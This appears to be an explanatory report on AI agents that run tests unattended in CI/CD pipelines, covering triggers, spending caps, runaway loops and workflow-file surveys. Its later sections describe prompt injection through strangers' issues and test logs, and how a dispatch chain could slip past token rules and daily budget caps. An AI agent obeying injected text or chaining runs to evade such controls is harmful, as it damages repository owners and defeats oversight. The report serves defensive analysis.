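# AI agents that run tests unattended in CI/CD pipelines, and their operational risks

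## How an agent comes to run tests without a person starting it

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of building, testing and releasing software automatically whenever its code changes. A team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. When a developer proposes a change, called a pull request on GitHub, an automatic pipeline compiles the code, runs the tests and reports whether they passed. Since about 2025, teams have been adding AI agents to these pipelines. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, in a loop, until it judges its task done. Some agents only explain why a test failed. Others edit the code or the tests, often with nobody watching.

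GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw), which lets developers describe an agent's task in ordinary English, is the easiest of these arrangements to count because every pipeline file it generates contains the same marker line. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, searched GitHub for that line and found 4,533 files in 1,528 repositories. Only 365 of those repositories had ten or more stars (a kind of bookmark from other users), so much of the total is probably experiments. The count also covers many tasks besides testing. The researchers classified the instructions in 288 files by hand and found that 51.7% contained instructions to investigate something, a broad category that includes both failed tests and general research, while 20.8% contained instructions to run tests, builds or similar checks.

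### The parts of a pipeline

Developers describe a pipeline in a workflow, a file in the repository that specifies what the pipeline does, when it runs, and with which permissions. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, which usually exists only for that job. A new runner doesn't have the project's code, so most jobs begin with a checkout, which copies the code onto it.

A test suite is a project's collection of tests. A small test calls one function with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A large test starts the whole application, clicks through it as a customer would, and may take an hour. Some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Many teams require the suite to pass before they merge a pull request into the main code.

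After the merge, the pipeline may install the new version on a staging system, a test copy that no customer depends on, and then on the live system, which has real users and real data. The two can look much alike from the runner, where often the only difference is a network address and a credential (a token, key or password that lets a run act on another system). What a run could damage therefore depends more on its credentials than on the name of its task.

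### Schedules, events and requests

A trigger is whatever starts a run. The oldest kind is a schedule. Teams have long run their slowest tests overnight to have the results by morning, and an agent can run on the same schedule. On Testkube, a platform for running tests, this takes a workaround because agents start only when a test workflow finishes. Testkube's *AI Agent Triggers* describes a dummy workflow that prints one line and passes at eight every morning, which starts an agent that writes a health report on the last 24 hours of test runs.

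An event is something that happens in the repository or the pipeline, such as someone opening a pull request, a build failing or a deployment finishing. For example, the repository of Z3, a theorem prover from Microsoft, contains instructions for an agent, *ci doctor*, that starts when another pipeline run ends. If that run succeeded, the agent exits. Otherwise it fetches the logs of the failed jobs and looks for a pattern. Testkube's users can choose whether an agent starts on every failure or only when a result differs from the previous one. Testkube recommends the second setting at first, because a workflow that stays broken would otherwise produce the same analysis repeatedly. An agent can also start after a deployment. Khelifi and colleagues quote a workflow that runs after each attempt to publish a project's documentation site. The agent checks the site if the attempt succeeded and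 opens an issue, an entry in the project's list of problems, if it failed.

The remaining kind of trigger is a request on demand. A person presses a button (a manual dispatch), types a slash command into a comment, or sets up another program to make the request. Microsoft's *MCP Beyond the Chat Window* (2026) describes a slash command in testfx, the repository of a Microsoft test framework, where a maintainer writes "/analyze-build-failure" under a pull request and an agent starts analyzing the failure. GitHub's gh-aw FAQ describes a request from another program, in which a tracking system such as Jira sends a web request that starts an agent whenever somebody files an issue. The person who filed the issue may not know that the agent exists.

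A run can count as unattended even when someone asked for it. Asking takes a few seconds, but the run takes minutes, and the person has no chat window in which to follow it or object. Red Hat, in *How to develop agentic workflows in a CI pipeline with cicaddy* (2026), uses the term "one-shot execution" for a run in which the trigger fires and the agent works alone, writes its output and exits. Unless the person who asked opens the log, they see the result but not the commands that produced it.

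Running an agent without a person present also affects whose permissions it uses. Some agents sign in to outside services as an individual user. Testkube does not let a trigger start such an agent, because no user is present to sign in. To use a trigger, a team has to give the agent a shared key, so the run uses a standing permission that belongs to no particular person.

### One run from start to finish

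In Microsoft's account of testfx, opening or updating a pull request starts a job on a runner, which checks out the code and builds it with an ordinary script. The script also saves a binary log, a detailed record of the build. The agent starts only if the build fails, as it did in the real run that Microsoft describes.

The agent normally needs at least two credentials, one to call the language model and one to read from the repository and perhaps write to it. In gh-aw, the agent has read-only access to the repository by default, and separate jobs write to it.

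The model then works in a loop. It picks a tool based on its instructions, receives the output, and uses that to pick the next action. In testfx, the agent queries the binary log through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Microsoft gives a plausible sequence in which the agent gets an overview to confirm that the build failed, then the errors with their locations, then the reason a particular build step ran. According to Red Hat, a single job takes 10, 20 or 30 such turns. The loop stops when the agent considers the task complete or has used up its allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure model usage.

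In this case, the job ended with a comment on the pull request. The comment listed the four projects that failed, out of 46 in the build, and the five errors. It gave the cause as a formatting violation at an exact line and column, and included a correction ready to apply. The comment doesn't affect whether the pull request can merge, because Microsoft left that to the repository's normal build.

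Microsoft has published scores for such diagnoses from 102 test runs on real build problems, on a scale from 0 to 5. An agent with the log tools averaged 3.68 and took 196 seconds, compared with 3.25 and 350 seconds for an agent without them. Microsoft treats the figures as directional. They compare only agents, so they don't show whether either does better than an engineer with the log. Both configurations took in more than a million tokens of input per problem on average, and very little of that would be visible in a short comment at the end.

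### What a script fixes in advance

A script did the first half of that run and would do it the same way every time. Its commands are in the file before it starts, where a reviewer can read them. An agent generates its commands during the run, based on its instructions, the model behind it and whatever text it reads along the way, including logs, error messages and sometimes strangers' comments. A reviewer of the workflow file can therefore check the agent's goal and limits, but not the commands it will run.

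Z3 also has a repair agent, *PR Fix*, whose task is to find out why a pull request fails its checks and push a correction. Its configuration file allows any shell command on the runner and sets a 20-minute limit, so nobody can tell from the file which commands the agent will run.

Developers want this looseness from an agent. GitHub defines agentic workflows by contrast with automation that follows fixed if-then rules, and some jobs are hard to reduce to such rules. For example, *ci doctor* reads logs that may record a missing dependency, a timeout or a shortage of memory, and has to determine whether the failure is new or an old one that looks different. A script for that would need a rule for each kind of message, and somebody would have to keep adding rules.

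Even the vendors propose leaving part of the pipeline to scripts. GitHub's FAQ keeps builds, tests and deployments scripted, and Red Hat recommends scripts wherever a team needs exact numbers. *CI Pipeline Monitor*, a set of agent instructions from Microsoft's .NET project, divides the work this way: "Deterministic steps are scripted. Agent does triage." Its Python scripts fetch the builds and extract the test failures. The agent reads the raw logs of crashes and timeouts for which the scripts found no useful error, groups failures by cause and searches for existing issues that describe them.

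A gh-aw file is divided the same way. The top part configures triggers, permissions and tools. The instructions come below it, with a median length of 556.5 words in Khelifi and colleagues' sample. gh-aw compiles the configuration into an ordinary workflow, so a change to the configuration takes effect only after someone recompiles it. The agent loads the instructions at each run, so a change to them applies from the next run.

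### Four kinds of test work

In most of the examples so far, the agent runs test suites or diagnoses failures, and ends with an explanation. A repair agent also changes the code, the test or the pipeline until the failure goes away, and usually offers the change as a pull request. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) reports that one such agent, the CI Failure Doctor, proposed 13 pull requests, of which maintainers merged 9. This is GitHub's own count for its own tool, the sample is very small, and a merge is weak evidence that a fix was right. One of the merged changes, for example, added retries to get past failed network requests, which can be the correct response to an unreliable network but can also hide a fault that someone should have investigated.

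Agents also write tests. Atlassian, which runs the code-hosting service Bitbucket, describes an agent that looks for code with little or no testing and opens a pull request with new tests for it. Finally, agents can explore a running application, trying things out without a prepared list of steps. The documentation-site check that follows a deployment is a limited form of this.

Exploration touches a live system by design if the application is live, as it may well be after a finished deployment. Running a suite can also touch one whenever the test settings point to a live database and the runner holds a working credential for it. That hazard existed long before agents, but a script makes the same calls every night, whereas an agent looking for a cause may try calls that nobody wrote down. Diagnosis from stored logs does not touch live systems, but diagnosis with tools connected to live services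 does. One of Red Hat's agents, for example, queries the request volumes and failure rates of a running service every day, though it only reads them.

When an agent repairs code or writes tests, its changes normally reach users only through a merge and a release, as long as it cannot change anything outside the repository. If it has an open shell and a deployment key, its assigned task no longer limits what it can reach.

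### Products in 2026

gh-aw was still in public preview in June 2026. GitHub's own Copilot is the default agent, but a developer can choose Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini instead. To have Claude Code run every day, a developer names it in the configuration, supplies a credential for Anthropic's service and adds a line with a daily schedule.

Atlassian's counterpart, Agentic Pipelines, was in open beta in May 2026. A developer adds an agent step to the Bitbucket pipeline file, declares the step's permissions, and sets it to run on a schedule or on a pull-request event. Atlassian advertises automatic repair of failed pipelines as one use. The service launched with the company's own agent, Rovo Dev, and Atlassian promised to support Claude Code.

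Testkube attaches agents to test outcomes and gives each trigger its own access token by default. If the token expires, the trigger stops firing. Red Hat's cicaddy is a framework rather than a service. It runs inside a team's existing pipeline system and uses models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Red Hat uses it internally through shared templates for GitLab's pipelines. Red Hat presents its main attraction as needing no new infrastructure, because the existing pipeline already has a scheduler, a credential store and a log. One daily job at Red Hat replaced a routine in which staff logged in to dashboards, copied out figures and wrote summaries. The time saving is plausible, but Red Hat publishes no measurement of it.

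### Three linked workflows at dotnet/runtime

The repository dotnet/runtime holds the core of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building applications. Microsoft counts more than 7 million monthly .NET developers, and a fault in this repository can reach all of them. The repository has many test pipelines, and some of the heaviest run only once a week or less. Khelifi and colleagues describe three agent workflows that look after these pipelines.

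Every 12 hours, a scanning agent investigates recent failures and files issues about them. Each issue should contain a signature, which is a fragment of error text. A separate service, Build Analysis, compares the signatures with later failures so that people can recognise an old fault when it recurs. A careless signature therefore causes problems beyond its own issue. kotlarmilos (2026), a project member writing under that account name, listed faults from the scanner's earlier runs. Some signatures were so general that they matched log lines from passing tests. Some issues were so badly formatted that Build Analysis skipped them without warning. The scanner could also open pull requests to disable failing tests, and some of these cited issue numbers that did not exist.

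The repair agent reads the scanner's issues, consults written guidance on the relevant part of the code and attempts a fix. If it finds one, it opens a draft pull request; otherwise, it asks the people who own that code for help.

The third agent runs once a day. It reads what the other two produced and how the maintainers responded, then proposes changes to their instructions, again as a draft pull request. In the version kotlarmilos (2026) proposed in *Improve ci-failure-scan emission rules and add daily feedback loop*, the agent scores the scanner's recent issues against a checklist. It also keeps a tracker with running figures, such as the share of issues that maintainers closed as "not planned", a rough measure of false alarms.

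Each of the three workflows runs on its own schedule, and none starts another. They exchange information only through the issues, pull requests and run records they leave in the repository. The feedback agent also uses the issue tracker to keep its own records from one day to the next.

In one case that completed the full cycle, the repair agent tried to change a platform-specific cryptography test, and the maintainers rejected the attempt. The feedback agent detected the rejection and proposed a rule that such cases go to the experts on that code. Its automated push failed, so the proposal was recorded only as an issue. On July 29, 2026, maintainers merged a reviewed pull request that added the rule to the shared guidance. The process worked as its designers hoped, with people deciding both to reject the change and to adopt the rule. Khelifi and colleagues caution that one project cannot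 show how common this is.

Maintainers also had to make many adjustments by hand. An early draft of the scanner's instructions included a rule for large outages: after a certain number of failures, the agent was to open one summary issue and stop filing individual ones. *Improve workflow and fix detection auth* (kotlarmilos, 2026) removed the rule because any significant outage triggered it and nobody could act on the summary. The same pull request shows how easily credentials can be misconfigured. The workflow uses a pool of personal tokens to pay for the model and its own token to create issues and pull requests. When one revision used the pool for both, the agent could no longer file anything because the personal tokens had no write access to the repository.

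Running on a schedule caused other faults. The scanner looked for earlier reports only among open issues, so if someone had recently closed one, a later run could file the same failure again. The feedback agent's pushes failed on scheduled runs because, unlike a run triggered by a pull request, a scheduled run has no pull request to push to unless the agent names one. *Tighten agentic CI workflow dedup and feedback emission* (kotlarmilos, 2026), merged in June, corrected both faults by editing only the instructions.

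One of these faults involved forks, the personal copies that developers make of a repository. A fork inherits the workflow files, including their schedules. In May 2026 a developer, David Hartglass, noticed that the scanner was also running twice a day on a fork of dotnet/runtime. To fix this, kotlarmilos proposed a condition in the workflow that allows jobs to run only in dotnet/runtime itself.

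## Runaway execution under trigger rules and spending limits

Runaway execution means runs, retries or spending that continue or multiply beyond what anyone intended. The scanner that kept running on a fork of dotnet/runtime is a mild case. Platforms publish their rules for what starts and stops a run, so anyone can work out which loops those rules permit. Measuring how often such loops occur requires metered records, and GitHub has published some for its own agents.

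### Runs that start other runs

A repair agent can get stuck in a loop if pushing a fix starts the tests and a test failure starts the agent again. GitHub gives every run a built-in workflow token, and according to its *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a run causes with this token don't start a new run, which prevents most such loops. When the agent pushes with this token, the fix reaches the repository, but a test workflow that normally starts on a push doesn't run.

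The rule has two exceptions. Dispatch events, which are requests from a person or program to start a workflow, always start one. A pull request that a run opens, updates or reopens also creates runs, but these wait until someone with write access approves them. Companies that host GitHub themselves may have an older rule, because GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists only the dispatch exception for Enterprise Server 3.20.

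The protection doesn't apply if the run uses a personal access token or the token of a GitHub App (a registered program with its own identity). GitHub applies the rule only to the workflow token, so it treats a push made with a developer's personal token like any other push by that developer. GitHub suggests using one of these other tokens when one workflow needs to start another, and notes that this also removes the approval step on pull requests. A team that wants its repair agent's work tested overnight has a good reason to switch tokens, but the switch removes an approval step that would have interrupted a loop.

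The length of a chain depends on m, the average number of further runs that each run starts. The first run starts m others on average, those start m² more, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1. That gives 2 runs at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the sum is infinite. In the repair loop, m is the share of corrections after which the tests fail again. An agent that fixes half of all failures at each attempt therefore needs a manageable two runs on average.

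However, the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and in practice that chance varies between failures. An agent might repair nine failures in ten on the first try but be unable to fix the tenth because an outside service is down or a password has expired. With 10% of first attempts failing, the formula gives about 1.1 runs per failure, but the agent will keep retrying the tenth failure until something else stops it.

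gh-aw adds limits of its own. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. Here m is 3, and after five further generations the total is 364 runs. By default, gh-aw therefore lets a run dispatch only one other workflow and assign work to only one agent, which GitHub says "ensures linear progression". That is true, but linear progression means m can still equal 1. A workflow that dispatches one successor every time doesn't multiply, and it doesn't end either. gh-aw also enforces a pause of five seconds between dispatches, but a run that may make only one dispatch has nothing to space out.

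### Two bots that answer each other

Comments can form a cycle in the same way. One bot posts a test report, a review assistant from another company replies, and the reply starts the first bot again. A gh-aw agent normally comments from an account that cannot start workflows, but an outside service that monitors the repository can still reply. The service uses its own app token, so its reply starts workflows as usual.

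How long two bots keep replying to each other depends on the product of their reply rates. If the first bot answers every comment and the second answers half of them, each round has an even chance of leading to another, and the exchange lasts two rounds on average. If both always answer, the product is 1 and the exchange doesn't end on its own. Making either bot ignore the other's account is enough to prevent this.

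gh-aw has an optional limit on how often one user can start a workflow. GitHub gives the example of five runs an hour, which slows an exchange between bots but still permits 120 runs a day. By default the limit exempts everyone with write access, so a bot that posts with a maintainer's personal token would probably escape it. Another setting, `stop-after`, gives a workflow an expiry time, such as 48 hours. That does end the exchange, along with whatever useful work the workflow was doing.

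### Retries inside one run

A single run can also loop. GitHub found this in Daily Syntax Error Quality, one of its own agentic workflows. The workflow copied test files to a temporary directory and tried to compile them there, but the sandbox's command allowlist permitted only relative paths and blocked every attempt. The agent then spent 64 turns reading source code by hand to work out what the compiler would have reported. Until GitHub fixed the one faulty line, this workflow had the highest token use in the project by GitHub's measure. In a run of another workflow, Glossary Maintainer, the agent searched GitHub's repositories 342 times, accounting for 58% of its tool calls, although its task required only the changes in local files.

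The cost of a run grows faster than its number of turns because the model services keep no memory between calls, so the agent's software resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, the model reads k tokens on the first turn, 2k on the second, and k·n(n+1)/2 in total over n turns. The total is 55 times k for ten turns and 1,275 times k for fifty, so a run with five times as many turns reads about 23 times as many tokens.

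Caching reduces the price of this repetition because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026) gives sample prices of $3 per million fresh input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. The table applies these prices to an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn. It leaves out the model's output and the small surcharge for writing to the cache.

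| Turns | Input tokens read | Cost without cache | Cost with full caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.33 | $0.09 |
| 30 | 930,000 | $2.79 | $0.44 |
| 50 | 2,550,000 | $7.65 | $1.04 |
| 64 | 4,160,000 | $12.48 | $1.59 |

With caching, 50 turns cost about 12 times as much as 10. The cost still grows with the square of the number of turns, but from a much lower base. The discount lasts only while the provider keeps the earlier text cached, so an agent that waits an hour for a test suite between turns may pay the full price again. Caching also lets a stuck agent run longer before a spending limit stops it. At these prices, it would pass $10 on turn 58 without caching and on turn 174 with it.

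### Scheduled runs that overlap

By default, GitHub allows several instances of the same workflow to run at once. If each run lasts longer than the interval between starts, the runs overlap, and the average number in progress is the duration divided by the interval. A 90-minute run that starts every hour therefore averages 1.5 instances in progress. The code-hosting service GitLab (2026) lets teams schedule agents as often as every 15 minutes, so an hour-long task could have four instances in progress unless later runs had to wait.

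Overlapping runs can interfere with each other, even though the overlap doesn't increase the number of runs per day. Two instances can report the same failure, push to the same branch or compete for the same test database. If the competition slows them down, each run lasts longer and the overlap grows.

A concurrency group prevents this by letting only one of its members run at a time. gh-aw creates one for each workflow and another for each AI engine. The team still has to decide what happens to the runs that arrive in the meantime, and each answer has an odd consequence for the 90-minute job on an hourly schedule:

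- With GitHub's default, one run can wait, and a newer arrival replaces it. About 16 of the 24 daily runs take place and GitHub cancels the others.
- Since May 2026, GitHub (2026) has also offered a queue of up to 100 runs. The queue would grow by eight a day and fill up in less than two weeks, after which GitHub cancels new arrivals. By then, a run would start about six days after its trigger.
- A team can instead have each new run cancel the one in progress. The job would then never finish, although the team would pay for an hour of every attempt.

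The default is the most sensible of these options for a test report, because only the latest result matters. In gh-aw, hourly runs seldom overlap because the agent has only 20 minutes unless the team raises the limit, as it must if its test suite takes an hour.

### What the limits leave open

A timeout limits how long a job can run, which is only loosely related to what the job costs. An agent that waits for a slow test uses few tokens, while one that reads large logs in quick succession uses many. gh-aw's default 20-minute timeout also covers only the agent step. Other jobs in the same workflow have GitHub's general limit of 360 minutes.

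Turn limits track cost more closely than timeouts do. GitHub's *Cost Management* recommends them to prevent runaway loops and gives 20 turns as an example, which would have cut the 64-turn loop by more than two thirds. But a single turn can add a huge log to the context, and every later turn resends it. A low limit also stops agents that are making slow progress on a hard failure. Neither a timeout nor a turn limit restricts the number of runs, and a concurrency group only makes a chain of runs execute one at a time.

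A per-run budget limits spending directly. gh-aw converts every provider's tokens into AI credits worth one cent each and, by default, stops a run at 1,000 credits, or $10. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, found the same default in GitHub's documentation in mid-November, after gh-aw left preview and became generally available on October 28, 2026. GitHub's advice on Copilot's command-line tool puts most model calls at more than 20 credits, so $10 would buy fewer than 50 of them, a modest number for an agent. The credits are also estimates, and GitHub warns that they may not match the provider's invoice.

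With only this $10 cap on each run, an hourly agent could run 720 times in 30 days and spend $7,200 without exceeding its budget. gh-aw's current defaults prevent this. Since June 2026, the *AI Credits Specification*, which is still a draft, has included a second cap of 5,000 credits ($50) per workflow in any 24 hours. An hourly agent that used its full budget each time would reach this cap after five runs, spending $1,500 in 30 days. It could spend close to $1,800 if each run used just under $10, because gh-aw checks the total only before a run starts and would allow a sixth. A team's agent could still spend $7,200 if the team had switched off the daily cap or raised it to $240 or more.

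Some teams have switched off the AI-credit caps. In June, a maintainer of Microsoft's .NET Android project, jonathanpeppers (2026), in *[gh-aw] disable AI-credit guardrails (max-daily / max-ai)*, removed both caps from two agents, one of which searches for fixes every night. That agent's schedule limits it to one run a night, but only time and turn limits restrict what the run can spend. An organisation can set different default caps for all its workflows through GitHub's shared variables. Under the specification, though, a value in the workflow file overrides those defaults, so anyone who can edit the file can lift the cap. The built-in defaults matter most for authors who never set a budget.

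gh-aw deliberately skips the daily cap check when a person starts the workflow by hand, types a slash command or applies a label that serves as a command, because blocking such a run would frustrate someone who wants it. It recognises a manual start by the absence of certain routing data, so it would also skip the check for a script that sends the same request without that data.

gh-aw also skips the check for repository dispatch events, which other programs use to start workflows, and leaves the budget to whatever sent the event. These events are also an exception to the rule on workflow tokens. A custom job that sent one at the end of every run would therefore get past both protections. If each run lasted 20 minutes and used its full $10, the chain would make 72 runs and spend $720 a day. This follows from the published rules, and it is no evidence that any team has built such a chain.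 It does fit a more general caution from InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), that gh-aw's separation of reading from writing doesn't extend to custom jobs.

Frequent trigger events can make an agent expensive even if it never gets stuck in a loop. GitHub warns that an agent triggered by every push to a busy repository can run hundreds of times a day, and suggests starting with scheduled runs because their cost is easy to predict. The daily spending cap may also restrict push-triggered agents less than it appears to. According to GitHub's cost guide in early June, the cap counted only runs started by the same user, but the specification from a few days later describes a total across all runs. If the count is still per user, ten developers pushing to the same repository each have a $50 daily allowance, for a total of $500.

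Organisation-wide budgets catch spending that the other limits miss, but each covers only some of the charges. GitHub's *Cost centers now support AI credit pools* (2026) describes two controls for a cost centre, a part of a company with its own accounts. A credit pool limits how much the cost centre draws from the usage included in the company's licences, and a budget limits the charges after that usage runs out. Setting only one leaves the other kind of spending uncapped. According to GitHub's *Billing*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge customers directly for their own models, so a limit on GitHub credits doesn't restrict those bills. Runner time is also billed separately.

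GitLab lets a company set a monthly limit on on-demand credits, and when spending reaches it, GitLab suspends its agents for every user on the subscription until the next month or until someone raises the limit (GitLab, 2026). One runaway agent could stop everyone else's agents this way. Spending can also slightly exceed the limit, because GitLab updates the usage data only periodically. Per-user caps limit the damage better, provided the runaway agent's spending counts against a user who has a cap.

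### GitHub's audit of its own agents

GitHub runs hundreds of agentic workflows in its own repositories, and in April 2026 it began measuring their token consumption. The agents call models through a proxy that keeps credentials away from them, and GitHub used this proxy to log every call. Each record contains the time, the model, the provider and the number of input, output and cached tokens. Two other agents read the records daily. The Auditor flags unusual consumption, such as a workflow that takes 18 turns when it normally takes four, and the Optimizer examines the flagged workflow and proposes changes. The daily reports also cover these two agents.

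Most of the observed waste came from ordinary inefficiencies rather than loops. Many workflows loaded tools they never used. A server with 40 tools adds 10 to 15 kilobytes of descriptions to every turn, even if the agent needs only two of those tools. Other agents spent whole turns fetching information that a script could have downloaded before they started. For an agent that checks pull requests for security problems, the fix was a filter that skips the model when the changes touch no sensitive files.

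To compare runs on different models, GitHub weighted tokens by approximate price. Cached input counts a tenth as much as fresh input, output counts four times as much as fresh input, and a multiplier reflects the model's price. Nine of the 12 workflows in the exercise were changed, and GitHub reports reductions for the five that had at least eight runs both before and after the changes.

| Workflow | Change in weighted tokens per run | Runs after the change |
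|---|---|---|
| Auto-Triage Issues | −62% | 109 |
| Smoke Claude | −59% | at least 8 |
| Security Guard | −43% | at least 8 |
| Daily Community Attribution | −37% | 8 |
| Daily Compiler Quality | −19% | 12 |

The figure for Auto-Triage Issues is the most convincing because it is based on many runs, and using scripts to fetch issue data plausibly explains the saving. Part of Smoke Claude's saving came from switching to a cheaper model. GitHub removed eight unused tools from Daily Community Attribution but reports that this made no difference, so something else must explain the 37% reduction, perhaps a lighter workload. A sixth workflow, Contribution Check, consumed 5% more after its change because the share of large pull requests had risen from 39% to 65%.

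GitHub sells the system it was measuring, and it chose both the metric and the workflows to report. It also had no control group. The Optimizer works on workflows that the Auditor has flagged, often for a recent rise in consumption, and consumption in some of those would have fallen back anyway. But GitHub also published the unfavorable result and an embarrassing configuration error, which it would have left out of a purely promotional account.

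GitHub estimates that Auto-Triage Issues, which runs about seven times a day, saved 7.8 million weighted tokens in total. GitHub gives no dollar amounts, but at the specification's sample price of $3 per million, that would be worth about $23. The argument for auditing is that one correction to an automated workflow saves tokens on every later run, and a company with hundreds of workflows can collect many such small savings.

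The audit also can't establish whether the cheaper runs did their work as well as before. For one workflow, GitHub checked that the number of turns, the output per call and the share of completed tool calls stayed stable. It acknowledges that these figures describe the process and that it had no measure of whether the results were correct.

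## What workflow files show about permissions, limits and outside text

An agent that has too many permissions or follows a stranger's instructions can do damage without exceeding its spending limit. Many of the settings that prevent this are in the workflow file, which anyone can read in a public repository. Several groups of researchers have analyzed thousands of these files.

### Agent workflows in 196,938 repositories

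*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest count of repositories with agent workflows. On October 3, 2026, the researchers searched an index of GitHub for every repository with at least 300 commits (recorded changes) and a commit within the past year, excluding forks. They didn't select for AI use, so the 196,938 results give an idea of how common agents are. Of these repositories, 6,345 (3.2%) had an agent workflow at some point in their history, and 4,598 still had one. Agent workflows were more common in new projects, appearing in 7.9% of repositories less than a year old and 2.6% of older ones. The search left out small projects and private repositories, so the results are weak evidence about pipelines inside companies.

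Agent workflows often have no distinctive file name, so the researchers wrote a program that looks for traces in the files. It accepts four kinds of evidence as strong:

- a call to an agent vendor's action, which is a reusable component that a workflow refers to by name
- a shell command that runs an agent
- the header that gh-aw writes into its compiled files
- a reserved file that prepares a runner for GitHub's Copilot

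A key for Anthropic's service doesn't count on its own, because an ordinary application that uses a language model needs one too.

To check the program, two of the researchers examined 576 of its records by hand without seeing its answers. They confirmed 98.8% of the gh-aw matches, 96.1% of the vendor actions and 81.9% of the shell commands. Many of the false shell-command matches only named or installed an agent. The program was much less accurate on files it couldn't parse, where 14 of 30 matches were correct. It also missed agents in 11 of 200 unmatched files that contained words such as "agent". These are good results for the main categories, although the weaker shell-command category grew from 7.3% of new agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 to 27.6% in the third quarter of 2026.

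Few of these workflows appear to be mainly for testing. The researchers inferred that 38.4% of the current ones review code, 34.4% sort issues or pull requests, and 5.7% implement changes. They don't report testing separately, so their figures on safeguards describe agents in pipelines generally.

### Repositories that remove their agents

Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10% of repositories remove their agent workflows within a month of adding them, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. The estimates account for repositories with less than a year of history after adopting agents, and they don't count replacing one agent workflow with another as removal. Another 174 repositories removed their agents on the day they added them.

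A team can delete a workflow for many reasons, so the 44% is not a failure rate. The team may have found the agent useless or expensive, or it may have moved the same agent into a shared workflow in another repository, which the program records as a removal. Some groups of removals came from a single decision. For example, Pulumi, which makes infrastructure software, dropped the Copilot setup files from 33 of its repositories together. Those files only prepare the environment for an agent and don't start one. Another 32 repositories, which hold packages for the R programming language, dropped their workflows on the same day in September 2026.

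The researchers also give no comparable figure for ordinary workflows, so it isn't clear how much of this turnover is specific to agents. I expect some of it is experimentation.

### How a stranger's text reaches an agent

Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue, write a comment or propose a pull request in a public repository. Each of these events can start a workflow, and GitHub passes the details to the run, including the title and text the person wrote. An agent that sorts issues or explains failed checks needs this text, so workflow authors often insert it into the prompt next to the instructions.

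The model then receives the instructions and the stranger's text together, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, to change what the agent does. A script can have a similar flaw, but the attacker's text has to work as code, and a programmer can prevent that by making the script handle the text strictly as data. There is no equally reliable fix for a model that takes instructions in ordinary language.

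Agents that run tests also take in outside text by other routes. A pull request supplies code, documentation and new tests, and a test can print any text to the log. An agent that reads those logs may therefore read text written by an outsider, even if it runs on a nightly schedule.

### Who can start a run and what it can do

The most obvious defence is to let only trusted people start the agent. In the files that Ogenrwot and colleagues examined, 85% of the workflows triggered by issues or comments restrict who can start them, but only 19% explicitly declare the workflow token's permissions. Only 24% of the vendor actions in this group are pinned to one exact version, which prevents a later change to the action from altering the workflow unnoticed.

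Scheduled and manually started workflows show the reverse pattern, with fewer restrictions on who can start them and more declared permissions and pinned actions. The missing restrictions matter less there because a stranger can't trigger a schedule, and GitHub requires write access to start a workflow by hand.

For event-triggered agents, though, the imbalance is a concern, because restricting who starts a run doesn't control whose text the agent reads. If a maintainer types a slash command under a stranger's pull request, the maintainer passes the check, and the agent then reads what the stranger wrote. The run's permissions determine how much harm a successful injection can do. Those permissions may still be narrow when the workflow file doesn't declare them, because the run then gets the repository's default, which the owners set elsewhere and which may be read-only.

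GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger needs particular care because it runs a workflow with the authority of the main repository, and potentially its secrets, even when the pull request comes from a stranger's fork. The researchers found 327 agent workflows that use it, and detected restrictions on who can start them in only 55%. They caution that their program infers these restrictions and that the results aren't definitive security assessments. I would still check the nearly 150 workflows without a detected restriction first.

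### Limits written into the instructions

A team can also put limits in the agent's instructions. The 288 gh-aw files that Khelifi and colleagues labelled by hand came from a set of 1,248 in 276 repositories. Each of the safeguards below appeared in only a minority of the 288:

| Content of the instructions | Share of the 288 files |
|---|---|
| A limit on time, retries, tokens, cost or amount of work | 38.2% |
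| Restrictions on files, network, permissions or other access | 13.9% |
| Defences against prompt injection | 9.4% |
| Protection of secrets or personal data | 7.3% |

Labelling of this kind involves judgment. The two coders initially agreed on 83.6% of their decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

The percentages also understate how many workflows have safeguards, because the researchers read only the instructions, not the configuration above them. gh-aw applies a spending cap by default, whether or not the instructions mention one. In ASP.NET Core, a Microsoft web framework, the instructions for one agent limit it to one comment, and the configuration enforces the same limit. If the agent ignored the instructions, gh-aw would still block a second comment. Khelifi and colleagues recommend using configuration for firm limits and instructions for explaining when and how to act, which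 seems right.

Prompt injection is harder to handle with settings, since none can make a model reliably ignore a request. One workflow in the 9.4%, from Microsoft's Azure project, tells its agent to treat issues and comments as untrusted. Such an instruction may help, but the model could still follow the attacker's text instead.

A rule for a review agent at dotnet/runtime forbids it from running builds, tests or any program supplied by the pull request. This removes much of the danger for an agent that only comments on code. An agent whose job is to run the tests can't follow such a rule, so its safety depends on the limits placed on the machine it uses.

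These limits can change after a team has reviewed them. Of the 365 projects with at least ten stars, 108 take the instructions for at least one workflow from another repository. If the owner of the original loosens a rule, a project that updates its copy may inherit the change. Among the files that the researchers could follow for at least 120 days, 78.2% were still being edited in the fourth month.

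### Tracing outside text through 13,392 workflows

The surveys above count safeguards, but a workflow that lacks one may have nothing for it to protect. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) looks instead for complete paths from a stranger's text to an action with consequences. It reports results for 13,392 workflows that use components from a set of AI-related actions, across 10,792 repositories.

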